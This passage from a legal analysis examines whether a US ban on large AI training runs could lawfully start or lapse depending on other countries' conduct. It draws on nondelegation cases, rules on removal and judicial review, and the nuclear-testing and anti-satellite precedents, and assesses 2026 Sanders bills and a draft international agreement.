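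Gorsuch would reach the same result for training runs without separating foreign from domestic powers. He would ask whether Congress had made the policy decisions and left the President a fact to find. A foreign trigger might make him somewhat more lenient about how the President establishes that another country has stopped training, because negotiating with other governments and gathering intelligence about them are partly the President's own work. It would not give the President independent power to imprison Americans for continuing their own training runs.

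Kavanaugh would probably allow more discretion if he accepted that a ban was part of foreign policy. But he said that some nondelegation limit applies even there, and he defended the 1977 Act partly by listing its restrictions, such as the requirement that the threat come largely from abroad. Kagan's 2025 test would require more guidance from Congress as the delegated power grew, so she might want a clearer trigger for a ban on a whole industry than Sutherland wanted for an arms embargo.

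Congress can make a ban begin on a definite event under the ordinary domestic rules, as the tobacco case showed. It needs the looser foreign affairs rules only if it wants the President to decide whether stopping American developers is a good idea. The foreign affairs argument would therefore help most with a badly drafted ban, where it is also least reliable.

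## Who may make the finding, and can a court review it?

Someone has to decide whether a trigger has occurred, however clearly Congress defines it. Suppose a ban on large training runs takes effect once someone finds that China has stopped its own runs. The President or a cabinet secretary is the obvious choice to make that finding. A Congress that distrusts Presidents might prefer an independent commission, one of its own committees or an international inspectorate, but court rulings limit all three. The choice also affects whether a developer who thinks the finding is false can challenge it in court.

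### The President or a department head

The Supreme Court has upheld statutes that assigned the finding to the President, as in *Field* and *Hampton*, and others that assigned it to a department head, as in the cases on the Brooklyn Bridge and the tobacco markets. Even when a statute names the President, a general law lets the President delegate the finding to a Senate-confirmed official unless that statute forbids it.

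The main difference is in how someone can challenge the finding in court. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) lets people harmed by an agency's final decision ask a judge to set it aside, for example because it is arbitrary. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), a dispute over the census, the Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA because Congress had not expressly made the President subject to it. A developer could therefore use the APA to challenge a finding by the Secretary of Commerce, but would need another legal basis to challenge the same finding by the President.

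Assigning the finding to a secretary does little to keep the President out of the decision. In 1833, the power to move the government's money out of the Bank of the United States belonged by statute to Treasury Secretary William Duane, who refused to use it. President Andrew Jackson fired him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order within days.

### An independent commission

From 1935, Congress could partly prevent this by giving a power to a commission whose members the President could fire only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court largely ended that option in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 29, 2026). President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Chief Justice Roberts, writing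 for six justices, held that the President must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises executive power. Otherwise, he reasoned, officials would not be accountable to the President, or the President to the voters.

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) suggests that a commission that certified what China was doing would hold executive power, even if it enforced nothing against anyone. A 1985 budget law told the Comptroller General, whom only Congress could remove, to calculate the spending cuts needed to meet deficit targets, and the President then had to order those cuts. The Court called that work executive because the Comptroller General had to interpret the law and his figures bound the President. A commission whose finding made training runs illegal would be doing similar work. Roberts made an exception for bodies like the Federal Reserve, which follows the tradition of the early national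 banks, but a new AI commission would have no such history.

A court would probably not strike down the commission itself. The Federal Trade Commission kept its powers and lost only its members' protection from removal. But the President would then control the trigger for the ban, even if members of Congress had accepted the ban because an insulated body controlled it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers without the protection. Gorsuch added that a President would probably veto any attempt to take the powers back. The 1985 budget law addressed this sort of problem by including a backup procedure, which used a joint resolution if the courts rejected the first procedure. An AI ban could include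 a similar backup.

The Congressional Research Service also listed tools that Congress still has, including quorum and supermajority requirements. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to make a finding. If the President fires two opponents, the remaining three members cannot make a finding until the Senate confirms a replacement. The President can therefore block a finding but cannot easily force one. Blocking a finding prevents the ban from starting under a start clause and keeps it in place under a lapse clause. The rule has to require four votes out of five seats, because a rule requiring four-fifths of the members in office would let the remaining three make a finding if they all agreed.

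A commission that only studied the evidence and published its opinion could probably keep its independence, since Roberts accepted that not every office carries executive power. The President or a secretary would still make the finding, but would have to explain any disagreement with the commission's report.

### Congress and its committees

Members of Congress might prefer to make the finding themselves. They can do so by passing a new law, but not by a vote of one chamber alone (*INS v. Chadha*, 1983).

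Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him stay because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The immigration statute let either house of Congress reverse such decisions. In December 1975, the House reversed the decisions for Chadha and five others, without debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court held that the House had exercised legislative power, because its action had the effect of "altering the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside Congress. The action therefore had to pass both houses and then go to the President for signature or veto.

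On that reasoning, neither a House vote nor a Senate Intelligence Committee certification that China has stopped training can start an AI ban. A concurrent resolution, which passes both houses but does not go to the President, would fail too. If these votes counted as triggering events, Congress could avoid the President's veto by writing its own later votes into statutes as conditions. A supporter could still argue that such a vote is just a future event, like the tobacco growers' vote in *Currin*, and could cite Justice Byron White, who thought it strange that Congress could hand broad powers to agencies but could not keep a check for itself.

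A joint resolution avoids the problem because it goes to the President and becomes a law. Congress used one in 1951 to end the state of war with Germany while a German prisoner was fighting removal under a wartime statute. A panel of the Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, pointed out that the Supreme Court treated the resolution as ending the government's power to remove him and did not ask whether the President agreed that the war was over. But President Truman had signed the resolution, so the example shows less about overriding a President than the panel suggested. If he had vetoed it, Congress would have needed two-thirds of each house to enact it.

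Congress can also delay the ban after a finding. The Act might provide that the ban begins sixty days after the finding unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, and could guarantee a vote within that period. The Court in *Chadha* accepted waiting periods of this kind. If the Act instead required a joint resolution of approval before the ban could begin, Congress would not be delegating the decision, but foreign governments would have little assurance that the United States would ever stop its own developers.

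### Foreign governments, international bodies and private experts

A foreign government's own conduct has been a proper trigger since the early republic, as in the plaster law of 1817. A clause that started the ban when China's foreign ministry agreed it should start would be different, because the ministry would be giving an opinion about American law. Justice Harrington's objection in *Rice v. Foster*, that a legislature may not make a crime depend on one person's assent, applies at least as strongly to a foreign official.

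A decision by an international body is harder to classify. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered the Montreal Protocol, a treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty let its members agree to exempt "critical uses" of the pesticide methyl bromide, and Congress had let the Environmental Protection Agency grant exemptions "to the extent consistent with" the treaty. In 2004, the members agreed on amounts for the United States and adopted decisions about using up existing stocks first. An environmental group sued, arguing that the agency's rule allowed more new production than those decisions permitted.

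The court held that the members' decisions were political commitments, not law that American judges could enforce. It reasoned that if they were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or let others amend a treaty without the Senate's consent. It avoided deciding whether either was constitutional by reading the statute and the treaty as creating no such power. The court did not rule out that Congress could give an international decision legal effect, which Congress had not clearly tried to do in this case.

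Suppose an international AI agency inspected data centers, and an American ban began automatically when the agency certified that every member had stopped large training runs. The government could defend the certificate as an event, like the growers' vote. But the growers were Americans voting on a rule for their own market. Foreign inspectors would be deciding a disputed fact that triggers a ban, and Americans could go to prison for violating it. A safer statute would require an American official to make the finding, with the inspectors' report as evidence.

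The Supreme Court accepted a similar division of work with a private body in *Consumers' Research*, the 2025 case about the phone and internet subsidy fund. A nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, projects the subsidies' quarterly cost, and the FCC uses its figures to set the charge that funds them. The challengers said the FCC had in effect let the company impose the charge. The Court answered that the company only advised the FCC, which appointed the company's board, approved its budget, barred it from making policy and could reject its figures. The Court contrasted this with a 1936 case in which Congress had let large coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors.

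A research institute could therefore estimate foreign computing power from satellite images for the official who makes the finding. Under the FCC's rules, the company's projections count as approved if the FCC does nothing for fourteen days. A drafter should not copy that rule for a criminal ban, because in *Panama Refining* Hughes insisted that the facts behind an order be shown before anyone is punished for breaking it. The official should have to sign and explain the finding.

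### How courts came to defer

The right official may still make a wrong finding. In *The Orono*, Justice Story refused to consider whether Madison was mistaken about Britain. Fifteen years later, in *Martin v. Mott* (1827), he took the same approach, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court. Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, ignored a call to serve in the War of 1812. A court-martial fined him $96, and he sued the official who seized his property to collect it. The statute let the President call out the militia in case of invasion or "imminent danger of invasion," and Mott argued that nobody had shown that either existed.

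Story held that the President's decision was "conclusive upon all other persons." He reasoned that an army could not function if every soldier could demand proof before obeying, and that the proof might include secrets. He also stated a general rule for interpreting statutes. If Congress gives someone a power to use based on his own opinion of certain facts, that person is the only judge of whether the facts exist. Since this is a rule about what Congress meant, Congress can provide otherwise in the statute.

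The Court applied the idea to tariffs in *United States v. George S. Bush & Co.* (1940). Under a later version of the law upheld in *Hampton*, President Roosevelt had changed the duty on canned clams from Japan to equalize production costs. The importer argued that the Tariff Commission had used the wrong exchange rate for the yen. The statute told the President to approve new rates if they were necessary "in his judgment," and Justice William O. Douglas held that his judgment about the facts was "not subject to review." This fits awkwardly with *Hampton*, where Taft had upheld the earlier law partly because Congress had told the President what to calculate. After *Bush*, an importer could not ask a court to check the calculation.

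*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) concerned the closing of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. Under a 1990 law, the Secretary of Defense recommended military bases to close, a commission revised the list, and the President accepted or rejected it as a whole. Senator Arlen Specter and others argued that the Secretary and the commission had broken the law's procedures. The Court held that their reports were not final decisions, so no one could challenge them under the APA, and that it could not review a choice the law left to the President's discretion. Chief Justice William Rehnquist was willing to assume that courts can hear some claims that a President violated a statute, and courts also decide what powers a statute gives, as in the 2026 tariff ruling. But if an AI ban required the Secretary of Commerce to report to the President and left the President free to decide whether to act, courts might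 be unable to review errors in the report at all.

In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), the Secretary of Commerce had a choice about whether to certify Japan, even though Congress had written "shall" in the statute. Under the law, he was to certify any country whose whaling or fishing would "diminish the effectiveness" of an international conservation program. For whaling, certification automatically cut that country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half. Japan kept hunting sperm whales after the International Whaling Commission set a quota of zero. In 1984, the Secretary agreed not to certify Japan if it promised to stop commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups sued, and two lower courts ordered him to certify.

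The Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. Justice White agreed that the Secretary had to certify a country once he found that its whaling diminished the program's effectiveness, but noted that Congress had not defined those words or said that every catch above a quota was enough. In White's view, the Secretary could reasonably think that a definite end to Japanese whaling would help the program more than a penalty. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought that hunting whales in defiance of a zero quota plainly undermined the program, and that the Secretary had replaced Congress's penalty with his own bargain.

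Harrison had also held back findings while he negotiated, but the Secretary could defend doing so more easily because the whaling statute's trigger was vague. If an AI ban depended on whether another country's training "undermines" an international halt, an official could tolerate some violations in exchange for a promise. The official would have much less room to bargain if the ban depended on whether anyone in that country had conducted a training run above a stated size.

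### The Alien Enemies Act

The largest recent dispute over a presidential finding concerns a law that is contingent legislation. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the President detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government perpetrates, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" and the President proclaims it. On March 14, 2025, President Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was doing this, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government. He ordered the removal of Venezuelan members aged fourteen or older who were not American citizens or permanent residents.

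The Supreme Court has not decided whether the proclamation was valid. In April 2025, it ruled that detainees had to file individual challenges where they were held, but were entitled to notice and a chance to go to court before removal. Judges then disagreed. In May, Judge Fernando Rodriguez permanently barred removals of a group held in southern Texas (Fishman 2025, *Federal Judge Launches a Predatory Incursion Against the Alien Enemies Act*). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Arevalo Millan v. Trump*, Judge John Holcomb in California in June described the President's power to decide when the Act applies as "close to unlimited," but blocked removals because the government had not shown that its procedures were fair.

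The Fifth Circuit panel in *W.M.M. v. Trump* ruled against the proclamation on September 2, 2025. The full court vacated that opinion four weeks later and reheard the case. On August 13, 2026, Chief Judge Elrod dismissed the appeal as moot because the government had removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but wrote separately that courts could not review the President's finding.

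| Judge or court | Who decides what happened? | Who decides whether it was an "invasion" or "predatory incursion"? |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez, May 2025 | The President | The courts |
| Holcomb, June 2025 | The President | The President, almost without limit |
| Fifth Circuit panel, September 2025 (vacated) | The President | The courts |
| Ho, August 2026 (writing for himself) | The President | The President |

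The panel accepted the President's account of events, including the disputed claim that Venezuela's government directed the gang. It then asked whether those events met the Act's terms, which it read as requiring something closer to a military attack. It also held that a President cannot simply announce an "invasion" and that the proclamation must describe what happened so that a court can compare it with the statute.

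*Mott* was the government's best precedent. The panel answered that the militia law repeatedly used phrases such as "as he may judge," which were absent from the 1798 Act. It also said that calling out troops against an invading army differs from detaining residents. The panel relied more on a 1932 case from the East Texas oil fields, where the governor had declared an insurrection and sent soldiers to stop overproduction. The Supreme Court treated his decision to call out troops as conclusive but upheld an order against using them to limit production.

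The President's power to call up the militia, the subject of *Mott*, has also returned to the courts. Presidents may call up the National Guard if they are "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws." In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the Guard in Chicago, reading "regular forces" as probably meaning the military. Judges thus still decided what the statute meant. OPB's *Trump administration asks court to drop its appeal* (2026) reports that the administration later asked to drop its appeal over troops in Portland.

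Ho argued that courts never question whether Congress was right to declare war, so they should not question a President who proclaims an invasion under the same sentence of the Act. But a declaration of war is a formal act of Congress that is itself the trigger, while an invasion is an event that may or may not have happened. The Act requires both the event and a proclamation of it, and Ho's view would make the first requirement redundant. His point about secrecy is stronger because, as in 1827, the evidence may come from sources that the government cannot reveal in open court.

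No appeals court ruling on the question now binds anyone. Steve Vladeck, a law professor, argued in August 2026 that the government had deliberately avoided one, and noted no public sign that anyone had been removed under the Act since March 15, 2025. He believed no other appeals were pending, but the government was still appealing Holcomb's order. It moved to drop that appeal on November 9, 2026, according to *DOJ Drops Appeal of Injunction Blocking Alien Enemies Act Deportations* (Laila, 2026), an article on a partisan website that quotes the motion. The Supreme Court has agreed to review a different proclamation of an "invasion," which restricts asylum at the border (Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border*), but it may resolve that case under the immigration laws and say little about who decides what an invasion is.

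Under the panel's approach, a court could reject a finding that China had "stopped" training if the President admitted that its data centers had only closed for repairs, but not if the President falsely said they had closed for good. Under the same approach, a court reviewing Madison's 1810 finding could have asked whether Cadore's conditional promise counted as a revocation, but not whether French officials were still seizing American ships.

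### What Congress can write into the Act

Ho quoted the Supreme Court's 1988 statement that courts hesitate to intrude on national security decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." Congress has provided for court review when the Secretary of State designates a foreign terrorist organization. The Secretary must compile a record before designating an organization and must publish the designation. The organization then has thirty days to sue in the federal appeals court in Washington, where the government may show the judges classified evidence in private. The court must set aside a designation that lacks substantial support in the record or the classified evidence.

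The procedure answers much of Story's concern about secrets, but judges have still limited their review. In 1999, the court checked whether two groups were foreign and had engaged in terrorism, but refused to review whether they threatened American security. An AI ban that copied the procedure would therefore work best with a trigger that did not mention security, such as the size of a training run.

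The easiest way to obtain review is to have a secretary make the finding and let it take effect without the President's approval, which avoids both *Franklin* and *Dalton*. If Congress wants the President to make the finding, the Act should expressly allow courts to review it. Phrases like "in the President's judgment" would weigh against review. Congress could also send every challenge to one court. Otherwise, the government could lose in several districts and avoid a general ruling by not appealing. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let Congress go further and bar people accused of breaking wartime price rules from contesting the rules at trial, because they could have challenged the rules earlier in a special court.

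Developers could contest a finding that started the ban, but the ban's supporters would have difficulty contesting an official's refusal to make one. The Constitution requires a plaintiff to have a concrete injury, even if Congress says that anyone may sue. A developer who must stop a training run plainly has such an injury, but a citizen who fears advanced AI and thinks the official is wrongly refusing to start the ban probably does not. The conservation groups in *Japan Whaling* could sue because their members watched and studied whales, but people who want an AI ban would struggle to show anything so specific.

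A deadline helps only partly. If a secretary misses it, a court can order a decision but usually cannot dictate the outcome, and someone with a concrete injury still has to sue. Congress can avoid that by specifying what happens if the Secretary does not act. For example, the Act might start the ban on January 1, 2028 unless the Secretary certifies by then, with a published record, that China is still conducting large training runs. If the Secretary did nothing, the ban would begin, and the people who wanted to challenge it would be developers, who could sue because the ban would injure them.

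## Which modern US bans have depended on what other countries do?

Congress has limited testing in two American weapons programs, with each limit set to lapse if another country tested. In 1985, it stopped a type of anti-satellite test until the President certified that the Soviet Union had conducted one. In 1992, it banned nuclear tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested. Both laws resemble an AI ban more closely than the nineteenth-century trade laws do, because they restricted a dangerous technology only as long as rivals did not test it. Unlike the anti-satellite ban, the nuclear ban could end without a finding by the President or anyone else.

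### The nuclear testing law of 1992

The testing law, the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, is section 507 of a 1992 spending act, *Public Law 102-377*. It stopped underground tests for nine months and then allowed up to fifteen, mainly of warheads with new safety features. It banned underground tests after September 30, 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test" after that date, which would end the ban.

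Congress did not require anyone to find that a foreign test had occurred, although it required formal decisions elsewhere in section 507. For example, before a test of a weapon's reliability, the President had to certify that the test was vital to national security. The drafters therefore knew how to require a certification but did not include one in the trigger.

In June 1992, the House voted 237–167 for a one-year halt to nuclear testing that would end if the President certified a test by a former Soviet republic, according to the League of Conservation Voters. Senator Mark Hatfield's amendment, offered on August 3, banned testing after 1996 regardless of what other countries did, according to the Senate debate record, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992). By the time both houses passed the bill in September, a test by any foreign state would end that ban.

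President George H. W. Bush signed the bill, but we can't infer much from that about his view of the trigger. His administration had threatened a veto. It dropped the threat partly because the bill also paid for a large science project in Texas, a state he needed for reelection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*.

### Foreign tests and American restraint

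India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan did so within weeks. North Korea conducted six tests between 2006 and 2017. On a plain reading of section 507, India's first test permanently lifted the American ban, because nothing in the section restores it when foreign testing stops.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) does not quite reach that conclusion, but it quotes the trigger, notes that several foreign states have tested since 1996, and calls the continuing US moratorium "voluntary." The Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to amend the section to add checks on a President's ability to resume testing, which would hardly be necessary if the ban still applied. Yet the old sentence remains in the United States Code, now in Title 10, as Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons* shows. Someone who read only the Code could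 not tell that the ban had probably ended 28 years ago, whereas a proclamation would have left a public record of its end.

The United States did not resume testing in 1998, because its Presidents saw little to gain. It had already conducted 1,054 tests, and government laboratories maintained the weapons with computer models and with subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. In August 2024, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the warheads, said there were "no technical reasons" to test. Opponents of testing also argued that if the United States resumed, Russia and China, which have conducted far fewer tests, would start testing too and catch up.

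This restraint is a poor guide to what would happen if an AI ban lapsed. The President alone could keep the nuclear moratorium going by not ordering a test, and even after an order the government would have needed two to three years to prepare. An AI ban would restrain several competing companies. If it lapsed, any of them that already had the chips could quickly start a training run, and its rivals would then have a strong reason to follow.

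In October 2025, President Trump told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) explained that the order was confusing because the Department of Energy tests the weapons, and later statements by officials did not settle whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. If the 1992 ban had ended in 1998, section 507 no longer required him to wait for another country to test, even though his wording made other countries' conduct sound like a condition.

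Senators responded in November with the *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025), a bill that would ban explosive tests until a foreign state conducted one after the bill became law, and would also require approval from Congress. The new date would stop India's 1998 test from counting.

A new trigger would be harder to apply than the old one, since nobody doubted in 1998 that India and Pakistan had tested. The State Department has reported since 2019 that Russia conducted experiments with some nuclear yield, and it has questioned China's conduct too. Both governments say they are observing a moratorium but have not said what they count as a test, according to the Hoover Institution. The 1992 law does not define "nuclear test" either. If India, Pakistan and North Korea had never tested, the American ban might now depend on whether a very small Russian experiment counted as a test.

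The United States is still trying to get better at detecting small nuclear blasts, and on September 30, 2026, it set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada for that purpose (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connected the experiment to allegations that China tests in secret. A "decoupled" explosion takes place in an underground space that muffles the shock. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits. Even nuclear tests, which are usually thought of as easy to observe, become a matter of dispute when they are small enough, and an AI training run produces no seismic signal to detect.

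### The anti-satellite limits of 1985 and 1986

In the early 1980s, the United States was developing a small missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at a satellite in low orbit. The Soviet Union already had a working anti-satellite weapon but had stopped testing it. Congress at first set conditions that concerned American conduct. On August 20, 1985, President Reagan certified, among other things, that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union (Reagan Library, 1985). The Air Force tested the missile against an old satellite the following month.

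Congress then made further tests depend on Soviet conduct. Section 8097 of *Public Law 99-190*, signed on December 19, 1985, barred spending on a test of the weapon against an object in space until the President certified that the Soviet Union had conducted such a test of "a dedicated anti-satellite weapon" after October 3, 1985.

Congress renewed the limit in November 1986, in section 231 of *Public Law 99-661* (1986). The new version prohibited the Secretary of Defense from carrying out a test, instead of cutting off funding. Only Soviet tests conducted after the law took effect counted, and the limit expired on October 1, 1987.

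The Soviet Union did not test, so Reagan could not certify that it had. In the White House's *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), his administration complained that the Soviets would probably keep refraining for as long as this served their purposes by "tying our hands." The administration was seeking permission to test, but its complaint was reasonable. A lapse clause tends to favor whichever side is ahead when the ban begins. The Soviet government already had a weapon in service, so it gave up little by not testing, and this kept the American ban in place.

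Supporters of the ban saw the same arrangement as its main benefit. Peace Magazine called the result an anti-satellite freeze, although the two governments had signed no anti-satellite treaty. The Soviet government also linked its restraint to American conduct. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own* reported a warning from Novosti, the official Soviet press agency, that an American test against a target in space would end Moscow's moratorium on deploying anti-satellite weapons.

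Both sides could also work around the wording. Congress had banned only tests against an object in space, so the Pentagon planned to have the weapon home in on the heat of a star. By May 1987, it had tested the weapon several times against empty points in space. A Soviet test counted only if the weapon was "dedicated". The White House thought the interceptor missiles around Moscow and two large lasers might also damage satellites, but a test of either would not have ended the American ban. An AI ban limited to training runs above a certain size would have similar gaps. Developers could still improve existing models by other means, and if the trigger used the same definition, a rival country could do so without ending the ban.

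In May 1987, the House voted 229–188 to keep barring anti-satellite (ASAT) weapon tests as long as the Soviet Union refrained, according to Voteview. In April 1988, it voted 205–197 against extending the ban indefinitely. By then the Pentagon had canceled the program because of opposition in Congress and technical problems, a Republican congressman said in the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*.

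### Automatic lapse and certified lapse

| | Nuclear tests, 1992 | Anti-satellite tests, 1985 and 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct ends the ban | Any foreign state's | The Soviet Union's |
| What that country must do | Conduct "a nuclear test" (not defined) | Test a dedicated anti-satellite weapon against an object in space |
| Who makes the finding | Nobody | The President |
| If a foreign test occurs and the President does nothing | The ban ends | The ban continues |
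| End date | None | October 1, 1987, in the 1986 law |
| Outcome | Ended by India's test in 1998, on a plain reading | No Soviet test to certify |

An advantage of an automatic lapse is that the President cannot keep the ban in place to bargain with, as Harrison did with his coffee proclamations. It worked tolerably in 1998 because the triggering event was unmistakable and only the government needed to know whether the ban had ended.

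Neither would be true of an AI ban. If the ban lapsed automatically when China resumed large training runs, an American company that heard rumors of one would have to decide for itself whether training was legal again. If it went ahead and the rumors were wrong, its managers could go to prison. Joseph Ingersoll made much the same complaint in *The Brig Aurora*. If the ban lapsed only when the President certified a violation, every developer would learn on the same day that training was legal. But the President might refuse to certify a real violation or certify one that never happened, and how far a court could correct either would depend on what Congress wrote about judicial review.

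Congress also has to decide whose conduct counts. In 1992, members of the House were thinking mainly of Russia, but the final wording allowed an Indian test to end the ban, even though it did little to make American tests more useful. An AI ban with a similar clause could lapse for every American developer because of one training run in a country that posed no competitive threat. A clause that named only China would avoid this but would not cover a Chinese company that trained its model in a data center abroad.

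The phrase "foreign state" also fits AI poorly, because governments conduct nuclear and anti-satellite tests, but private companies train most advanced AI models. If the Act copied the 1992 wording, someone could argue that a training run by a Chinese company was not an act of China. The Act would have to specify whether such a run counts, and whether it matters that the Chinese government allowed it.

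### Limits on the government and limits on citizens

Both laws are weaker precedents for an AI ban than they look. The nuclear law covers only tests "conducted by the United States," and the first anti-satellite law cut off federal money. Under the Constitution, officials may not spend federal money unless Congress appropriates it, so Congress could have refused to pay for the tests at all or agreed to pay only on a condition. A defense contractor might have lost business, but nobody faced a fine or prison for breaking either law.

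The nondelegation doctrine matters much less in that setting. When a foreign test lifted the nuclear ban, the President regained a choice about how to run a government program but gained no power over private citizens. Thomas's concern about core legislative power would not arise, and Gorsuch could point out that weapons programs overlap with the President's own role as commander in chief. A developer facing prison for a training run could raise these differences if the government cited the 1985 or 1992 law.

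India's 1998 tests also triggered a law that did bind private parties. A 1994 amendment to the Arms Export Control Act requires the President to impose a fixed list of sanctions after determining that any country other than the five recognized nuclear powers has detonated a nuclear device. One sanction forbids American banks to lend to that country's government, except for purchases of food and other farm goods. President Clinton made the determination for India within days of its first test, and for Pakistan later that month. By the end of the year, Congress had given him the power to waive many of the sanctions.

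This modern start clause has a definite trigger, requires a presidential finding and sets out consequences that Congress wrote itself, so it is a better model for an AI ban than either weapons law. But it restricts Americans' dealings with a foreign government, much as the 1934 arms embargo did. An American bank could no longer lend to the Indian government, but it could still lend to customers at home.

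## Would an AI ban with a foreign trigger survive in court?

Two bills that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026 would each immediately halt part of American AI development, regardless of what other countries do. Some people in the industry want the United States to stop only if its rivals stop too. Whether courts would accept a law with that condition depends mostly on the wording of the clause that starts or ends the ban.

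### Two bills and a draft agreement

The stricter bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI. Sanders and Casar summarize the penalties in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*: a person who violated either rule could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty."

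In that summary, neither the ban nor the pause depends on foreign conduct. The sponsors would instead make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A foreign trigger is one concession that might win over some of its opponents.

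The pause is still contingent legislation, but its trigger is domestic. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (arithmetic steps performed by a computer) and ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Congress would write the rule and choose the event that ends the pause, so the pause itself should be fairly easy to defend.

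The trigger is unusual, though, because the government controls whether it happens. Madison could misjudge whether France had revoked its edicts, but only France could revoke them. A President who disliked the pause could fill the new department quickly and have it issue short, permissive rules, while one who liked the pause could leave a few posts empty. Large departments always have vacancies, so "fully staffed" would need a definition. Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't identify anyone to announce that the pause is over, and a developer risking prison would want an announcement.

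The delegation problem would become more serious once the pause ended. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and the department would write the rules. A court would ask whether Congress had told the department enough about what those rules should require. Justice Thomas would probably see writing them as an exercise of core legislative power if people could go to prison for breaking them. If a court struck down the power to write rules, the department could not meet the condition for ending the pause, so a pause meant to be temporary could last until Congress passed another law.

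Sanders's earlier bill of March 25, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a list of aims, such as federal review of AI products before release, and that expressly ended the moratorium. No official would make a finding, so Congress would delegate nothing. The list has little legal force, because a later Congress could end the moratorium in one sentence without meeting any of the aims.

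Section 4 of the same bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, does contain a foreign trigger. The Secretary of Commerce "shall prohibit" exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. But Congress has not yet passed the laws on the list, which include guarantees that new data centers create union jobs and that local communities can reject them. The Secretary would have to compare foreign laws with hypothetical American ones. If a country had strict safety reviews but weak unions, the Secretary would find no standard in the bill for deciding whether its laws were comparable.

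A court might tolerate that wording in a rule about exports, where Congress has long given officials wide discretion. It would be much riskier in a ban on what Americans do at home.

The bill's findings also show why someone might add a foreign trigger to such a ban. A start clause would write into law a condition that two AI executives have put on their support for slowing down. According to the findings, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

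*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts the kind of foreign commitment that a start clause could refer to. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt superintelligence development. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft agreement would forbid a run of that size, but the Sanders–Casar pause would not cover it.

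The draft agreement would require each country to prohibit the work it covers within that country's borders, impose penalties, and pass or amend statutes "as necessary," so Congress would still have to write the American ban. That statute could use the agreement's entry into force as its trigger. Anyone could verify that date, but the Act would also need to specify which countries must have joined by then, because an agreement in force without China would not give Hassabis or Amodei the assurance they wanted.

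An American lapse clause would conflict with the draft's rules on withdrawal. A country that left would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, remove its large clusters of AI chips from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. Other members could still take "Protective Actions" against it after it left, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. If the United States joined the agreement but Congress let the American ban lapse as soon as China broke the rules, American developers could resume training that day under American law, but the United States would still have to give the other members a year's notice before leaving. The drafters of the agreement and of the statute would have to resolve this conflict together.

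### Five sample clauses

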